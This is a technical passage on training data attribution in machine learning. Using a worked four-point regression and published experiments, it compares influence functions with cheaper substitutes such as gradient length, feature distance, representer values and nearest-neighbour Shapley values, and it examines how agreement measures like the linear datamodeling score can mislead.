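Gradient length alone takes the least compute of any score, and it can show that some points have little or no influence. If g_i is zero at the minimum of a strictly convex loss, the remaining gradients also add up to zero, so refitting without the point changes nothing for any query. If g_i is short but not zero, the absolute influence is at most |g_q| |g_i| / λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H.

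A long gradient guarantees much less, because it may lie in a direction that the other data determine firmly. Self-influence, for example, lies between |g_i|²/λ_max and |g_i|²/λ_min. So of two points, the one with the longer gradient is certain to have the larger self-influence only if its gradient is more than √k times as long as the other's, where k is the condition number. In the four-point regression, it must be more than three times as long.

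Gradient length does not depend on the query, so it ranks the training points the same way for every prediction. It also has no sign, so it gives A and D, whose gradients are equally long, the same score even though removing them shifts the query's prediction in opposite directions. At best, it measures how much a point matters to the model in general.

The length of a point's gradient at the end of training can mislead, because a point with high leverage pulls the fit towards itself and ends up with a small residual. In linear regression, if point i has residual r_i and leverage h_i, the model fitted without it would miss it by r_i/(1 − h_i). With a residual of 0.5 and a leverage of 0.95, that error is 10. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* describes a related "low-loss penalty": gradient-based estimators consistently assign little importance to confidently predicted examples.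 It reports a remedy, replacing every gradient with its unit vector, but this also discards the useful information in the length.

### Finding points that don't matter

In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested gradient length on unlearning, a task that suits it. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. They asked whether an unlearning algorithm could skip examples that had hardly affected the model.

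They compared three ways to find such examples: Koh and Liang's influence approximation, LESS (which compares compressed gradients), and gradient length. For the first two, they tried both self-influence and average influence on test examples. For the third, they picked points whose gradients were short at checkpoint 5 of 12 and stayed short, which avoids relying on the final gradient alone. They describe this score inconsistently, in one place as a measure of how little the model's outputs change.

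They then removed the lowest-scoring points, retrained the model, and measured its accuracy on the removed points. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, and SQuAD, a set of questions about short articles. On the photographs, every method could remove about 2,000 points with little loss of accuracy. LESS with self-influence generally did best, at about 5,000 points from CIFAR-10 and 8,000 from SQuAD. Gradient length did worse than the self-influence versions of both methods but better than the versions that used test examples.

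The methods agreed only partly on which points to remove. Kleiman and colleagues compared the 14,000 lowest-scoring CIFAR-100 images using Jaccard similarity, the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either:

| Pair of methods | Jaccard similarity | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length and influence approximation | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Gradient length and LESS | 0.21 | 0.27 |
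| Influence approximation and LESS | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Gradient length and a random set | 0.11 | 0.09 |

A similarity of 0.37 means that the two sets share about 54% of their images, and 0.21 means about 35%. Gradient length therefore agreed with the influence approximation better than LESS did. The random baseline looks odd, because two independent random sets of 14,000 out of 50,000 images should have a similarity of about 0.16. Comparing the rows is therefore safer than relying on the absolute values.

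The study uses cosine similarity between neighbouring examples, not between gradients, on the idea that a training point with a close neighbour is redundant. Kleiman and colleagues used each method to choose 100 of 500 CIFAR-10 training images to remove, then retrained the model. When the influence approximation chose the images, the retrained model classified them with near-perfect accuracy. Cosine similarity did worse but still beat random removal. They did not include gradient length in this test. Gradient cosine couldn't have replaced self-influence in the larger test, because every gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself.

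The strongest argument for gradient length here is that it takes less computation than influence. Skipping low-influence points cut one unlearning algorithm's running time on CIFAR-10 from 61 to 30 seconds. But computing influence on test images for the whole dataset took about seven hours on one H100 GPU, and it would take over 800 such runs to save that much time. Recording gradient lengths during training adds almost no computation, though they are unavailable for a model that comes without checkpoints.

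The accuracy test is limited because a retrained model can classify an easy photograph correctly whether or not that photograph affected other predictions. The study also looked for points that have an effect individually, and Kleiman and colleagues warn that it can therefore misjudge duplicates, such as the hundred copies of D.

### Does normalising discard real influence?

Two earlier comparisons tested the same four scores in ways that favour different answers. Hanawa and colleagues checked how often the highest-scoring training example belonged to the class that the model predicted for the query. Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the top 500 training examples for each of 50 queries, retrained, and measured the change in the probability of the original prediction. They used film reviews and sentence pairs, where the model predicts whether the first sentence implies the second. For pairs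 that the model wrongly labelled "implies" because the sentences shared many words, they also checked whether the sentences in the top training pair shared many words.

| Score | Top example in predicted class | Change after removal, film reviews | Change after removal, sentence pairs | Word overlap of top pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.37 | −0.53 | −0.41 | 0.43 |
| Relative influence | 0.78 | −0.54 | −0.35 | 0.55 |
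| Gradient dot product | 0.70 | −0.52 | −0.45 | 0.43 |
| Gradient cosine | 1.00 | −0.53 | −0.28 | 0.55 |
| Random choice | not tested | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.40 |

The first and last columns support normalising. The top examples by plain influence and by dot product had hardly more word overlap than randomly chosen ones, so they explained little about this particular mistake. When examples were removed, however, normalising made almost no difference for film reviews, and for sentence pairs the examples with the highest dot products had a much larger effect than those with the highest cosines. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed only 50 examples, the cosine did slightly better than the dot product on both datasets, although neither beat random choice on sentence pairs.

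The class test is a poor guide to influence. In Koh and Liang's model of handwritten ones and sevens, the dot product and the cosine would both score perfectly on it because of the same error that gives many images the wrong sign. Hanawa and colleagues present the test as a minimum requirement for explanations that users find plausible, which is a different goal from predicting the effect of removing a training example.

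At language-model scale, some evidence favours normalising gradients even when the goal is to estimate influence. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing* found that scaling gradients to unit length was critical to how well its method retrieved passages that affect the model's predictions. *Influcoder* (2026) likewise uses the cosine to avoid giving too much weight to examples with long gradients. The survey suggests a possible reconciliation, which is that gradient length significantly affects training but existing estimators often overemphasise it.

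In a small model at its minimum, influence does not overemphasize training points with long gradients. The length of g_i belongs in the influence formula, which accurately predicts the parameter shift for points with low leverage. An outlier that ranks as most influential for every query may really affect every prediction. Dawid and colleagues therefore use plain influence to find outliers and relative influence to find the training points that their network treats as similar to a query.

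Han and colleagues separate the two kinds of information by subtraction instead of division. They subtract each training point's average over all queries from its standardised scores, then subtract the average that remains within each group of similar queries. Suppose one point scores 10 and 6 for two queries and another scores 0 and 2, so the first ranks higher for both. Subtracting each point's average leaves 2 and −2 for the first point and −1 and 1 for the second, so each ranks higher for one query. The averages can still be used to measure general importance. When they removed the 3,000 segments with the highest scores at a given level and fine-tuned again, the results indicated a real effect at that level, including the level common to all outputs.

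## Nearest neighbours and feature similarity

Nearest-neighbour scores require only the distance between the query and each training point, rather than the per-point gradients that every score so far requires. Of the substitutes that depend on the query, they take the least computation and leave out the most of the influence function.

In linear regression, exact influence is

r_q × r_i × x_q^T H^-1 x_i

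A distance between inputs leaves out both residuals and H^-1. Only the third factor has anything to do with closeness, and even that link is loose:

|x_q − x_i|² = |x_q|² + |x_i|² − 2 x_q^T x_i

If all training inputs have the same length, the one nearest the query also has the largest dot product with it, as Koh and Liang note. If the lengths differ, a long input is far from the query even when both point in the same direction.

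For example, the best-fitting line through the origin for 100 points at x = 1, y = 1.1 and one point at x = 10, y = 9 has slope 1. A query at x = 1 has 100 neighbours at distance zero and one training point at distance 9. Removing one of the neighbours moves the prediction from 1 to 0.9995, because the model fits that neighbour to within 0.1 and 99 copies remain. Removing the distant point moves the prediction to 1.1, a change about 200 times as large. The distant point has a leverage of 0.5, compared with 0.005 for each neighbour.

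### Distances in the four-point regression

In the four-point regression, the query is at (1, 2) with a residual of 1, and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 36 and 4. The rescaled distances below come from dividing each input's first coordinate by 6 and its second by 2, the square roots of those entries.

| Point | Input | Distance to query | Rescaled distance | x_q^T H^-1 x_i | Residual | Exact influence |
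|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 2.24 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 3 | 1.75 |
| B | (3, −1) | 3.61 | 1.54 | −0.42 | 1 | −0.42 |
| C | (−3, 1) | 4.12 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| D | (−3, −1) | 5.00 | 1.64 | −0.58 | 3 | −1.75 |

Plain distance ranks the points A, B, C, D, while exact influence ranks them A, C, B, D from most helpful to most harmful. B is closer than C because B lies on the query's side of the first axis, along which the inputs vary most. Rescaling shrinks that axis, after which distance gives the same order as exact influence.

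Whether rescaling works depends on two conditions. The square of the rescaled distance is

h_q + h_i − 2 x_q^T H^-1 x_i

where h_q is the same for every training point. If the leverages h_i are also equal, as they are here, the rescaled distance sorts the points by the third factor of the influence formula. The residuals must then leave that order unchanged. Equal residuals always do. Here they are unequal, but the larger ones belong to A and D, which were already at the two ends.

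Changing the observed values from 7, 3, −1 and −1 to 5, 5, 1 and −3 breaks the second condition. The fitted coefficients, the leverages and all the distances stay the same, but the residuals become 1, 3, 3 and 1. The exact influences are now 0.58, −1.25, 1.25 and −0.58, so C is the most helpful point and B the most harmful. With the original training data, changing the query's observed value from 4 to 2 makes its residual −1 and reverses the order of the exact influences. No distance between inputs can reflect either change.

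The far end of a distance ranking is also easy to misread. D is the farthest point, but its influence is as large as A's, with the opposite sign. A point with the same leverage and no influence would have a rescaled distance of 1.24, between C and B.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that x_q^T H^-1 x_i is positive whenever the rescaled distance is below √h_q. Here √h_q is 1.01, and A and C are both closer than that. For such close neighbours, the sign of the influence depends only on whether the two residuals have the same sign. In logistic regression, the label determines the sign of the residual, so a close neighbour helps if it has the query's label and harms otherwise. The size of the effect still depends on the size of the neighbour's residual.

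### Removing terms on real images

Koh and Liang compared influence scores on handwritten ones and sevens, with a seven as the query. Dropping either the training residual or H^-1 alone distorted the scores. Dropping both left only the dot product of the two images, multiplied by a constant for the query, with a plus sign for matching labels and a minus sign otherwise. These scores were far from the true influences. They still use the labels, so they contain more information than the raw distance between images.

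Koh and Liang also show a training image of a seven that harms the prediction for the query. The model treats the two images as very different, so training on one lowers the predicted probability that the other is a seven. The dot product of the images does not show this effect. Koh and Liang report similar trends for other queries, but they show scatter plots without correlation coefficients and compare the dot product with the influence formula rather than with refitting.

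### Distance in a network's last layer

For neural networks, people usually measure distance between the activations of the last hidden layer. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, describes the underlying assumption that the training examples most similar to a query had the greatest influence on the model's prediction. According to the survey, this assumption may fail if the features do not align with the model's decision boundaries.

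A network's output is a linear function of its last-layer features, so the algebra from linear regression applies if we refit only the last layer with squared loss. The exact influence is then r_q r_i f_q^T H_f^-1 f_i, where f_i is the last-layer feature vector of training point i and H_f is the sum of f_i f_i^T. Feature distance therefore leaves out the same residuals and kind of curvature, as well as any effect of a training point on the earlier layers. But the features are learned from the labels, and a network that has learned to separate two classes usually places examples of the same class close together, while raw inputs of the same class need not be close.

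The scale of the features is partly arbitrary, like the units of an input. Many networks use neurons that output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise. Multiplying the weights into such a neuron by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but makes the neuron's contribution to squared distances 100 times as large. The last-layer influence stays the same, as it does when an input changes units.

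### Representer points

Representer points put the training residual back. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018), the network's output for a query becomes a sum with one term per training point. This requires a penalty on the last layer's weights. With squared loss and a penalty of λ/2 times their squared length, the gradient of the total loss is zero when

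λθ = Σ r_i f_i

Dividing by λ and multiplying by the query's features gives

prediction for the query = Σ r_i f_i^T f_q / λ

and each term is the representer value of one training point. For other losses, r_i becomes minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The result holds wherever the gradient is zero, so a deep network need not reach its lowest possible loss.

The representer value and the last-layer gradient dot product both omit the inverse Hessian. The dot product, r_q r_i f_q^T f_i, is the representer value multiplied by λ r_q. For a model with one output, the two scores therefore rank the training points identically if the query's residual r_q is positive, and in reverse order if it is negative.

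A representer value measures what a training point contributes to the current prediction, which is different from what would happen without it. In the four-point regression with a ridge term of λ = 4, the coefficients become (0.9, 0.5) and the prediction for the query is 1.9:

| Point | Residual | Representer value | Change in prediction after removal and refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 4.75 | −1.90 |
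| B | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| C | 1.2 | −0.30 | −0.32 |
| D | 2.2 | −2.75 | 1.10 |

The representer values add up to 1.9, as they should, but they don't measure the effects of removing points. If they did, the last column would show the same numbers with the signs reversed. Instead, removing B raises the prediction, even though B contributes 0.20 to it. This can happen because refitting without B changes the residuals of the other three points, and therefore their contributions.

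The values also depend heavily on the penalty λ. With λ = 0.04, A's value is about 377 and D's is about −373, although the prediction is only 2.98. As λ goes to zero, the values grow without limit and increasingly cancel, while the effects of removing points converge.

To test their method on finding wrong labels, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse photographs, fitted logistic regression, and corrected labels in the order each method suggested. Representer values found about as many wrong labels as influence did, and the corrected data gave higher test accuracy. However, they ranked the points only by the size of the loss derivative, which in logistic regression is the size of the residual. The ranking did not use feature similarity, so the test supports using residuals to find wrong labels but is not evidence about similarity.

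Representer values were much faster to compute than influence functions on CIFAR-10. Influence functions took 267 seconds per query on average, while representer values took 0.1 seconds per query after a one-time 7 seconds to fine-tune the last layer.

Yeh and colleagues also report that for over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, influence was exactly zero for every training image. They attribute this to a loss that is flat around the query. When a model is almost certain of the right label, the query's residual is so small that the computer may round the product to zero. Representer values avoid this because they explain the output, so they do not contain the query's residual. Measuring influence on the output instead of the loss would also avoid it, while keeping H^-1.

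Their most useful example explains a model's errors rather than estimating the effect of removing training data. A network for recognising animals misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those with the most negative representer values for the antelope class. These four images contained antelopes but were labelled as other animals, such as zebra and elephant. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes as a drawback that the method uses only the final layer's features, whereas influence functions use the whole model.

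Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, extend the idea to any score that multiplies a training point's importance to the model, which is the same for every query, by its similarity to the query. They prove that only scores of this form satisfy a set of natural requirements. Exact influence in linear regression has this form, with r_i as the importance and x_q^T H^-1 x_i as the similarity. A plain nearest-neighbour score gives every training point the same importance.

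### Nearest-neighbour Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Each member receives their average contribution over all the orders in which the team could have assembled. Computing it for training data generally requires training a model on every possible subset. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, found an exact shortcut for K-nearest-neighbour models, which predict a query's label from the K closest training points.

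For a classifier, the winnings of a subset are the number of its K closest points that have the query's label, divided by K. Sort the N training points from the nearest, number 1, to the farthest, number N, and let m_i be 1 if point i has the query's label and 0 if it does not. If K is at most N, the values are

s_N = m_N / N

s_i = s_(i+1) + (m_i − m_(i+1)) / K × min(K, i) / i

The recursion works inwards from the farthest point. Two adjacent points in the order are interchangeable unless exactly one of them has the same label as the query. Even then, if the closer one is the ith point, swapping them matters only when fewer than K of the i − 1 closer points are already present, which has probability min(K, i)/i. Sorting takes most of the time, on the order of N log N operations per query. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to 10 million points.

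In an example with K = 1 and four training points, only the nearest and third-nearest points have the query's label. The Shapley values, from the farthest point to the nearest, are 0, 1/3, −1/6 and 5/6. They add up to 1, the score of the full training set. The second-nearest point has a lower value than the third-nearest because its label differs from the query's, whereas a plain distance measure would ignore labels and rank it higher.

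These values describe a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no fitted parameters and therefore no residuals or curvature. Someone who uses them to choose data for a logistic regression is valuing the data for a different model. The farthest point's value can never exceed 1/N, even if the point has high leverage in the regression. Even for the nearest-neighbour classifier, the values don't measure the effect of removing a point. In the example, removing the nearest point would reduce the winnings from 1 to 0, and removing any other single point would change nothing.

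According to *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (2023), nearest neighbours is the only commonly used model with an efficient exact algorithm for Data Shapley values. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) addresses the harder case of regression with unequally weighted neighbours. In every case, the values are exact only for the nearest-neighbour model.

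### Using neighbours only as a shortlist

A safer use of distance is to narrow the search, then compute influence only for the remaining candidates. *FastIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) did this for a BERT model with 14.7 million trainable parameters, trained on about 390,000 sentence pairs. Computing influence over all the pairs took more than two hours per query, so FastIF scores only the k training examples closest to the query in the model's final representation. This can miss influential examples that are farther away, but distance doesn't affect the scores of the examples it keeps.

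Guo and colleagues measured how many of the most influential examples the shortlist contained. With k = 50,000, an eighth of the data, it contained close to 60% of them, compared with around 15% for a random shortlist. With k = 5,000, it contained about 20%, compared with 1.5%. Selecting by distance therefore did far better than chance, but it still missed many of the most influential examples.

The reported times are for shorter lists:

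| Shortlist | Original H^-1 estimate, one GPU | Faster H^-1 estimate, one GPU | Faster H^-1 estimate, four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 2 hours | not reported | not reported |
| 10,000 | 14.7 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10.9 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

The headline speed-up of about 80 times is for k = 1,000. The 1,000 nearest examples are all among the 5,000 nearest, so a shortlist of 1,000 cannot contain more than about 20% of the most influential examples. Accepting such low recall saves little time, because each additional 1,000 candidates adds about 0.1 minutes in the last column. A shortlist of 50,000 should therefore take between six and seven minutes.

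When the model's prediction was correct, the shortlist contained more of the most harmful examples than of the most helpful ones, and when the prediction was wrong, the reverse was true. A likely reason is that close examples with the same label as a correctly classified query usually have small residuals, so the close examples with large residuals have a different label and push the prediction away from the correct one. Around a misclassified query, the close examples with large residuals more often share its true label.

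A shortlist of nearest points also misses points like D, which is far from the query x_q in the rescaled coordinates but only 0.60 from the query's mirror image, −x_q. Searching around both x_q and −x_q would find A and D, the two points with the largest absolute influence. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) search in both directions using compressed gradients of the model's output.

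Their score measures how much the uncertainty about the query's prediction would grow without a group of training points. In linear regression this uncertainty depends on the inputs but not on the observed values. Removing point i raises the variance of the prediction, in units of the noise variance, from h_q to

h_q + (x_q^T H^-1 x_i)² / (1 − h_i)

For the four-point query, the variance rises from 1.03 to 1.71 without A or D, and to 1.38 without B or C. The score is unsigned and contains no residuals, but unlike plain distance, it includes curvature.

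Tailor and colleagues assume that the noise is large to turn this into a fast vector search. The inverse matrix then drops out, much as it does under heavy damping, and the score for a single point is proportional to the square of a dot product. After each selection, they correct the query vector for what the chosen points already explain, so that the search doesn't keep returning near-duplicates.

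### Features trained to match influence

In a small model, the exact influence is the dot product of the vectors H^-½ g_q and H^-½ g_i. Nobody can compute these vectors exactly in a large network, so several recent methods train an encoder to produce short vectors whose similarities reproduce the results of a slower method.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, trained their encoder on the results of actual retraining. They fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded its loss on held-out examples. They then trained the encoder to give a subset a higher score for a held-out example when fine-tuning on that subset led to a lower loss. The encoder also gives more weight to the members of a subset that are most similar to the query, so a subset's score is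 not a plain sum over its members. Because the encoder learns from retraining, it could in principle capture effects that the influence formula misses.

*Influcoder* trains an encoder to reproduce gradient cosines, which takes far less preparation. With only 300 training examples, the encoder matched the larger model's rankings better than gradients from smaller models did. Even an encoder that reproduced the cosines perfectly would inherit their errors, including those caused by omitting the inverse Hessian. The encoder was 35 times as fast as LoGra, a method that compares compressed gradients with a curvature correction, but it performed significantly worse on kinds of data it was not trained on.

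Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, worked with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Their slow score uses an approximate inverse curvature matrix to estimate how much removing a training image would change the model's output around a generated image. They then trained a small network to predict that score's rankings from the diffusion model's activations. To test a method, they removed the 2% of training images it ranked highest for each query, retrained the model, and generated the images again from the same random noise. A test result of 0.5 means that the images changed no more than after random removals, and 1 means that they always changed more.

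| Test | Measure | Features not trained for attribution | Trained features | Gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, average of four text datasets | Linear datamodeling score × 100 | 7.7 (same encoder before training) | 26.2 | 18.5 (LoGra) |
| *Influcoder*, finding toxic training examples | Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.54 (same encoder before training) | 0.65 | 0.66 (LESS) |
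| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Change after removal | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.84 (their slow score) |
| Liu and colleagues, paintings | Change after removal | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.89 (their slow score) |
| Liu and colleagues, captioned photographs | Change after removal | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 (their slow score) |

Training the features helped in every row. Used without this training, the last-layer activations of Sun and colleagues' language model scored only 3.9, below the untrained encoder, a separate and much smaller model. In *Influcoder*'s ranking test, activation similarity also did worse than every gradient-based method. For the captioned photographs, however, neighbours in a general-purpose image encoder scored 0.73, about the same as two earlier gradient-based methods at 0.71 and 0.73. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) had already noted that simply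 matching image features could outperform earlier attribution methods on text-to-image models. A crude similarity measure can therefore do about as well as an influence estimate when that estimate is poor.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether residuals matter. Their slow score leaves out both the residual and the leverage of the training image. Adding the residual changed the result by −0.3%, and adding both changed it by +0.3%. Residuals mattered more in the four-point regression, where swapping their sizes changed the whole order, but the two settings differ. Liu and colleagues' score squares the effect, so the sign of a residual doesn't affect it, and they also scale the gradients. The residual in a diffusion model is its error in removing random noise, which may vary less between images than the errors of a regression with outliers. Replacing their curvature estimate with another reduced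 the result by 5.1%. They leave open the general question of when a model's activations contain enough information to represent influence.

An encoder can inherit the weakness of a shortlist from its training data. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, trained an encoder on scores from a method that takes two hours per query on 100,000 images. To save time, they computed scores only for the 10,000 nearest neighbours of each of their 5,000 generated images. A tenth of the time, they trained the encoder on a random image from outside those neighbours and gave it the worst possible rank without computing its score. The encoder therefore learns that distant images don't matter, which would be wrong for a distant image with high leverage.

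The test is stricter than the training because it compares the encoder with a complete ranking of the training images for 110 other queries. Before training, text features matched that ranking better than image features did. After training, image features matched it better than text features, and a combination of the two matched it best.

A learned similarity can also work where influence is unavailable. Computing influence on the loss requires the query's observed value, which is unknown until the experiment has been run. In drug discovery, *AssayMatch* (2025) uses attribution scores from *TRAK* to fine-tune embeddings of the written descriptions of laboratory tests, so that it can rank training data for a new test before anyone has measured a result.

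Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, choose a distance from theory and do not train an encoder. For a finite set of training images, the best possible noise remover has an exact formula. It averages over the training images, and the weight of each is proportional to

exp( −(squared distance to the noisy image) / (2 × noise variance) )

where each training image is first scaled to match the noise level. For this ideal model, the distance determines how much each image contributes. But a model that followed the formula exactly would only reproduce its training images. Zhao and colleagues therefore apply it to small patches, which can match anywhere in an image, following a theory of how real diffusion models create new pictures. They report results close to those of gradient-based methods, with no access to the model at all.

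## How agreement is measured and what each measure hides

Papers that compare a low-compute score with influence often report only one measure of agreement, and the choice of measure can determine whether the two appear to agree. In the four-point regression, the gradient dot product correlates strongly with exact influence but has the wrong sign for half the points.

### Several measures for one pair of scores

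| Measure | Dot product against exact influence | Changes to the scores that don't affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive one |
| Spearman correlation | 0.80 | Anything that keeps the order |
| Overlap of the two most helpful points | 1 of 2 | Anything that keeps the same two points on top |
| Overlap of the two largest absolute scores | 2 of 2 | The same, and also any change of sign |
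| Sign agreement | 2 of 4 | Any change of size |
| Size error after the best single rescaling | 2% for A and D, 127% for B and C | Multiplying all scores by the same number |

Adding a constant to every score changes neither correlation. If we add 2 to every exact influence in the example, all four scores become positive, so every point looks helpful. The new scores still have Pearson and Spearman correlations of 1 with the old ones.

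The Spearman correlation gives every position in the ranking equal weight, but people usually look only at the top. Suppose a substitute ranks 1,000 training points and puts the ten most helpful ones last, with the other 990 in the correct order. Its Spearman correlation with influence is 0.94, but its top ten contains none of the right points. A substitute that ranks the top ten correctly and shuffles the rest has an expected Spearman correlation of 0.03.

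Correlations also hide errors of size, such as the systematic underestimates for groups and for highly influential points that *Testing Most Influential Sets* describes.

Papers also differ in whether they correlate the scores within each query or across all pairs of queries and training points. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, compare their methods at the level of individual pairs. Two queries in the four-point regression, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a residual of 1, show the difference. Within each query, the dot product is exactly proportional to influence, so the correlation is 1. But the constant of proportionality is 36 for one query and 4 for the other, so pooling all eight pairs lowers the correlation to 0.6. The pooled figure is right for comparing scores between queries, but too pessimistic for ranking training points one query at a time.

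### What the linear datamodeling score measures

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation, across subsets of the training data, between each subset's summed scores and the result of retraining on it. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) use random halves of the training data as the subsets and average the correlation over queries.

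If effects are additive, the Pearson version of the LDS equals the Pearson correlation between the individual scores and the individual effects. Suppose each training point i has the score t_i and adds a fixed amount a_i to the query's output. Across random subsets of the same size, the covariance between the summed scores and the outputs is a constant times the covariance between t_i and a_i across the training points. The variances of the summed scores and the outputs are the same constant times the variances of t_i and a_i, so the constant cancels in the correlation.

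The Spearman version is almost the same. Vary and colleagues found that the sums and the outputs are close to jointly Gaussian, in which case

Spearman correlation = (6/π) arcsin(Pearson correlation / 2)

and the two differ by at most about 0.02. The LDS therefore has the blind spots of a Pearson correlation, despite its use of ranks. In the version of the four-point data with 100 copies of each point, effects on the query's prediction are nearly additive, and the gradient dot product would have an LDS of about 0.95 with half of its signs wrong.

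The result also depends on which output the test uses. With three-point subsets of the original four points, the LDS of exact influence is 1 if the output is the query's prediction and 0.4 if it is the loss, because only the loss is curved. Vary and colleagues use a log-odds margin for their classifiers and the loss for a language model, so their values for the classifiers and the language model are not strictly comparable.

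Random variation between training runs is one of two sources of error that pull the LDS towards zero. When R runs are averaged per subset, this noise divides the Pearson version by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the real differences between subsets. Vary and colleagues estimate a λ of 3.43 for an image network on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task. With the usual five runs, a perfect method could reach only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. A strictly convex model fitted to its minimum has no such noise.

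The other source is the number of subsets, which matters for small models too. With m subsets, the expected Spearman correlation differs from its true value ρ by 3(τ − ρ)/(m + 1), where τ is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Since τ is usually closer to zero than ρ, the bias is usually towards zero. For Gaussian data with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, ten subsets give 0.44 on average instead of 0.48. When Vary and colleagues correct for the bias, 32 subsets give the same accuracy as 96 without the correction.

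Adding up scores also ignores joint effects, such as the effect of removing A and C together from the four-point regression. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out more generally that models of the data can have different joint effects but the same individual scores, and therefore the same LDS.

*Concept-TRAK* (2025) points out that more than half of the images in a collection of celebrity portraits may share an attribute such as eyeglasses. A model can still produce eyeglasses after half of the collection is removed, because many examples remain. The effect of removal grows sharply only once enough of them are missing. The paper instead checks whether the top-ranked images contain the concept, which avoids this problem but does not measure the effect of removing images.

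### Two earlier comparisons on text

In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured agreement between scores directly, by computing the average Spearman correlation between pairs of methods for 100 queries and 500 training examples, on film reviews and sentence pairs. Influence and the gradient dot product ranked the examples similarly, and so did relative influence and the gradient cosine. They took this similarity as a sign that the Hessian may not be necessary. Distances between features correlated only modestly with any of the gradient-based scores.

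I think this conclusion is too strong. They estimated the inverse Hessian using LiSSA with a large scaling factor, which can add unintended damping and so make influence more like the dot product. The high agreement could therefore partly reflect how they computed influence. The two methods' top 10 and top 50 examples also overlapped strongly, which shows that the high rank correlation wasn't hiding disagreement about the top examples, but unintended damping could have increased this overlap too.

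They also ran the removal test described earlier with 50 examples instead of 500. The table shows the average change in the probability of the original prediction:

| Score | Film reviews, 50 removed | Film reviews, 500 removed | Sentence pairs, 50 removed | Sentence pairs, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Representer values | −0.114 | −0.490 | −0.002 | −0.230 |
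| Feature distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Random choice | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |

On sentence pairs, feature distance did best of these methods when 50 examples were removed, and influence did best when 500 were. With 50 removed, influence was no better than random choice, whose standard deviation was about 0.02. A test at only one removal size could therefore have favored either method, depending on the size chosen. The test also measures only the combined effect of removing the top-ranked examples, so it doesn't show whether those examples were in the right order or whether any lower-ranked examples had the wrong sign.

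Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, ran a similar comparison on logistic regression with a ridge term, a model that suits influence functions better. They trained it on 6,920 film reviews and removed between 50 and 3,000 points, chosen at random or by influence, relative influence, gradient dot product, gradient cosine or one of three similarity measures. Removing points by their influence on the predicted probability changed the predictions most on average, more than removing them by their influence on the loss.

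In logistic regression, influence on a single query's predicted probability and influence on its loss rank the training points in either the same order or exactly the reverse. This is because the gradient of the probability is p_q(1 − p_q)x_q and the gradient of the loss is (p_q − y_q)x_q, which are both multiples of x_q. Any difference in results between the two must therefore come from which end of the ranking is removed. Yang, Jain and Wallace measured the absolute change in probability, so a move in either direction counted as a success.

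Their main experiment is a stricter test because the sizes of the scores matter. They looked for a set of training points whose removal would flip a prediction, adding up influences on the predicted probability until the total crossed the decision threshold. For film reviews represented by word counts, they found a set for 78% of the queries, and refitting without it flipped the prediction for all of them. For tweets represented by BERT features, they found a set for 90%, but the prediction flipped for only 73%.

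Even this test doesn't detect when influence underestimates the effects, because the set is then larger than necessary and the prediction still flips. A second method, which updates the parameters and recomputes influence as it shrinks the set, reduced the average set for the film reviews from 247 points to 151 without lowering the success rate.

### Success at a task

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* separates measures of how well a method predicts model outputs, such as the LDS, from tests on particular applications, such as finding wrong labels. According to the paper, the application tests measure only part of a method's quality.

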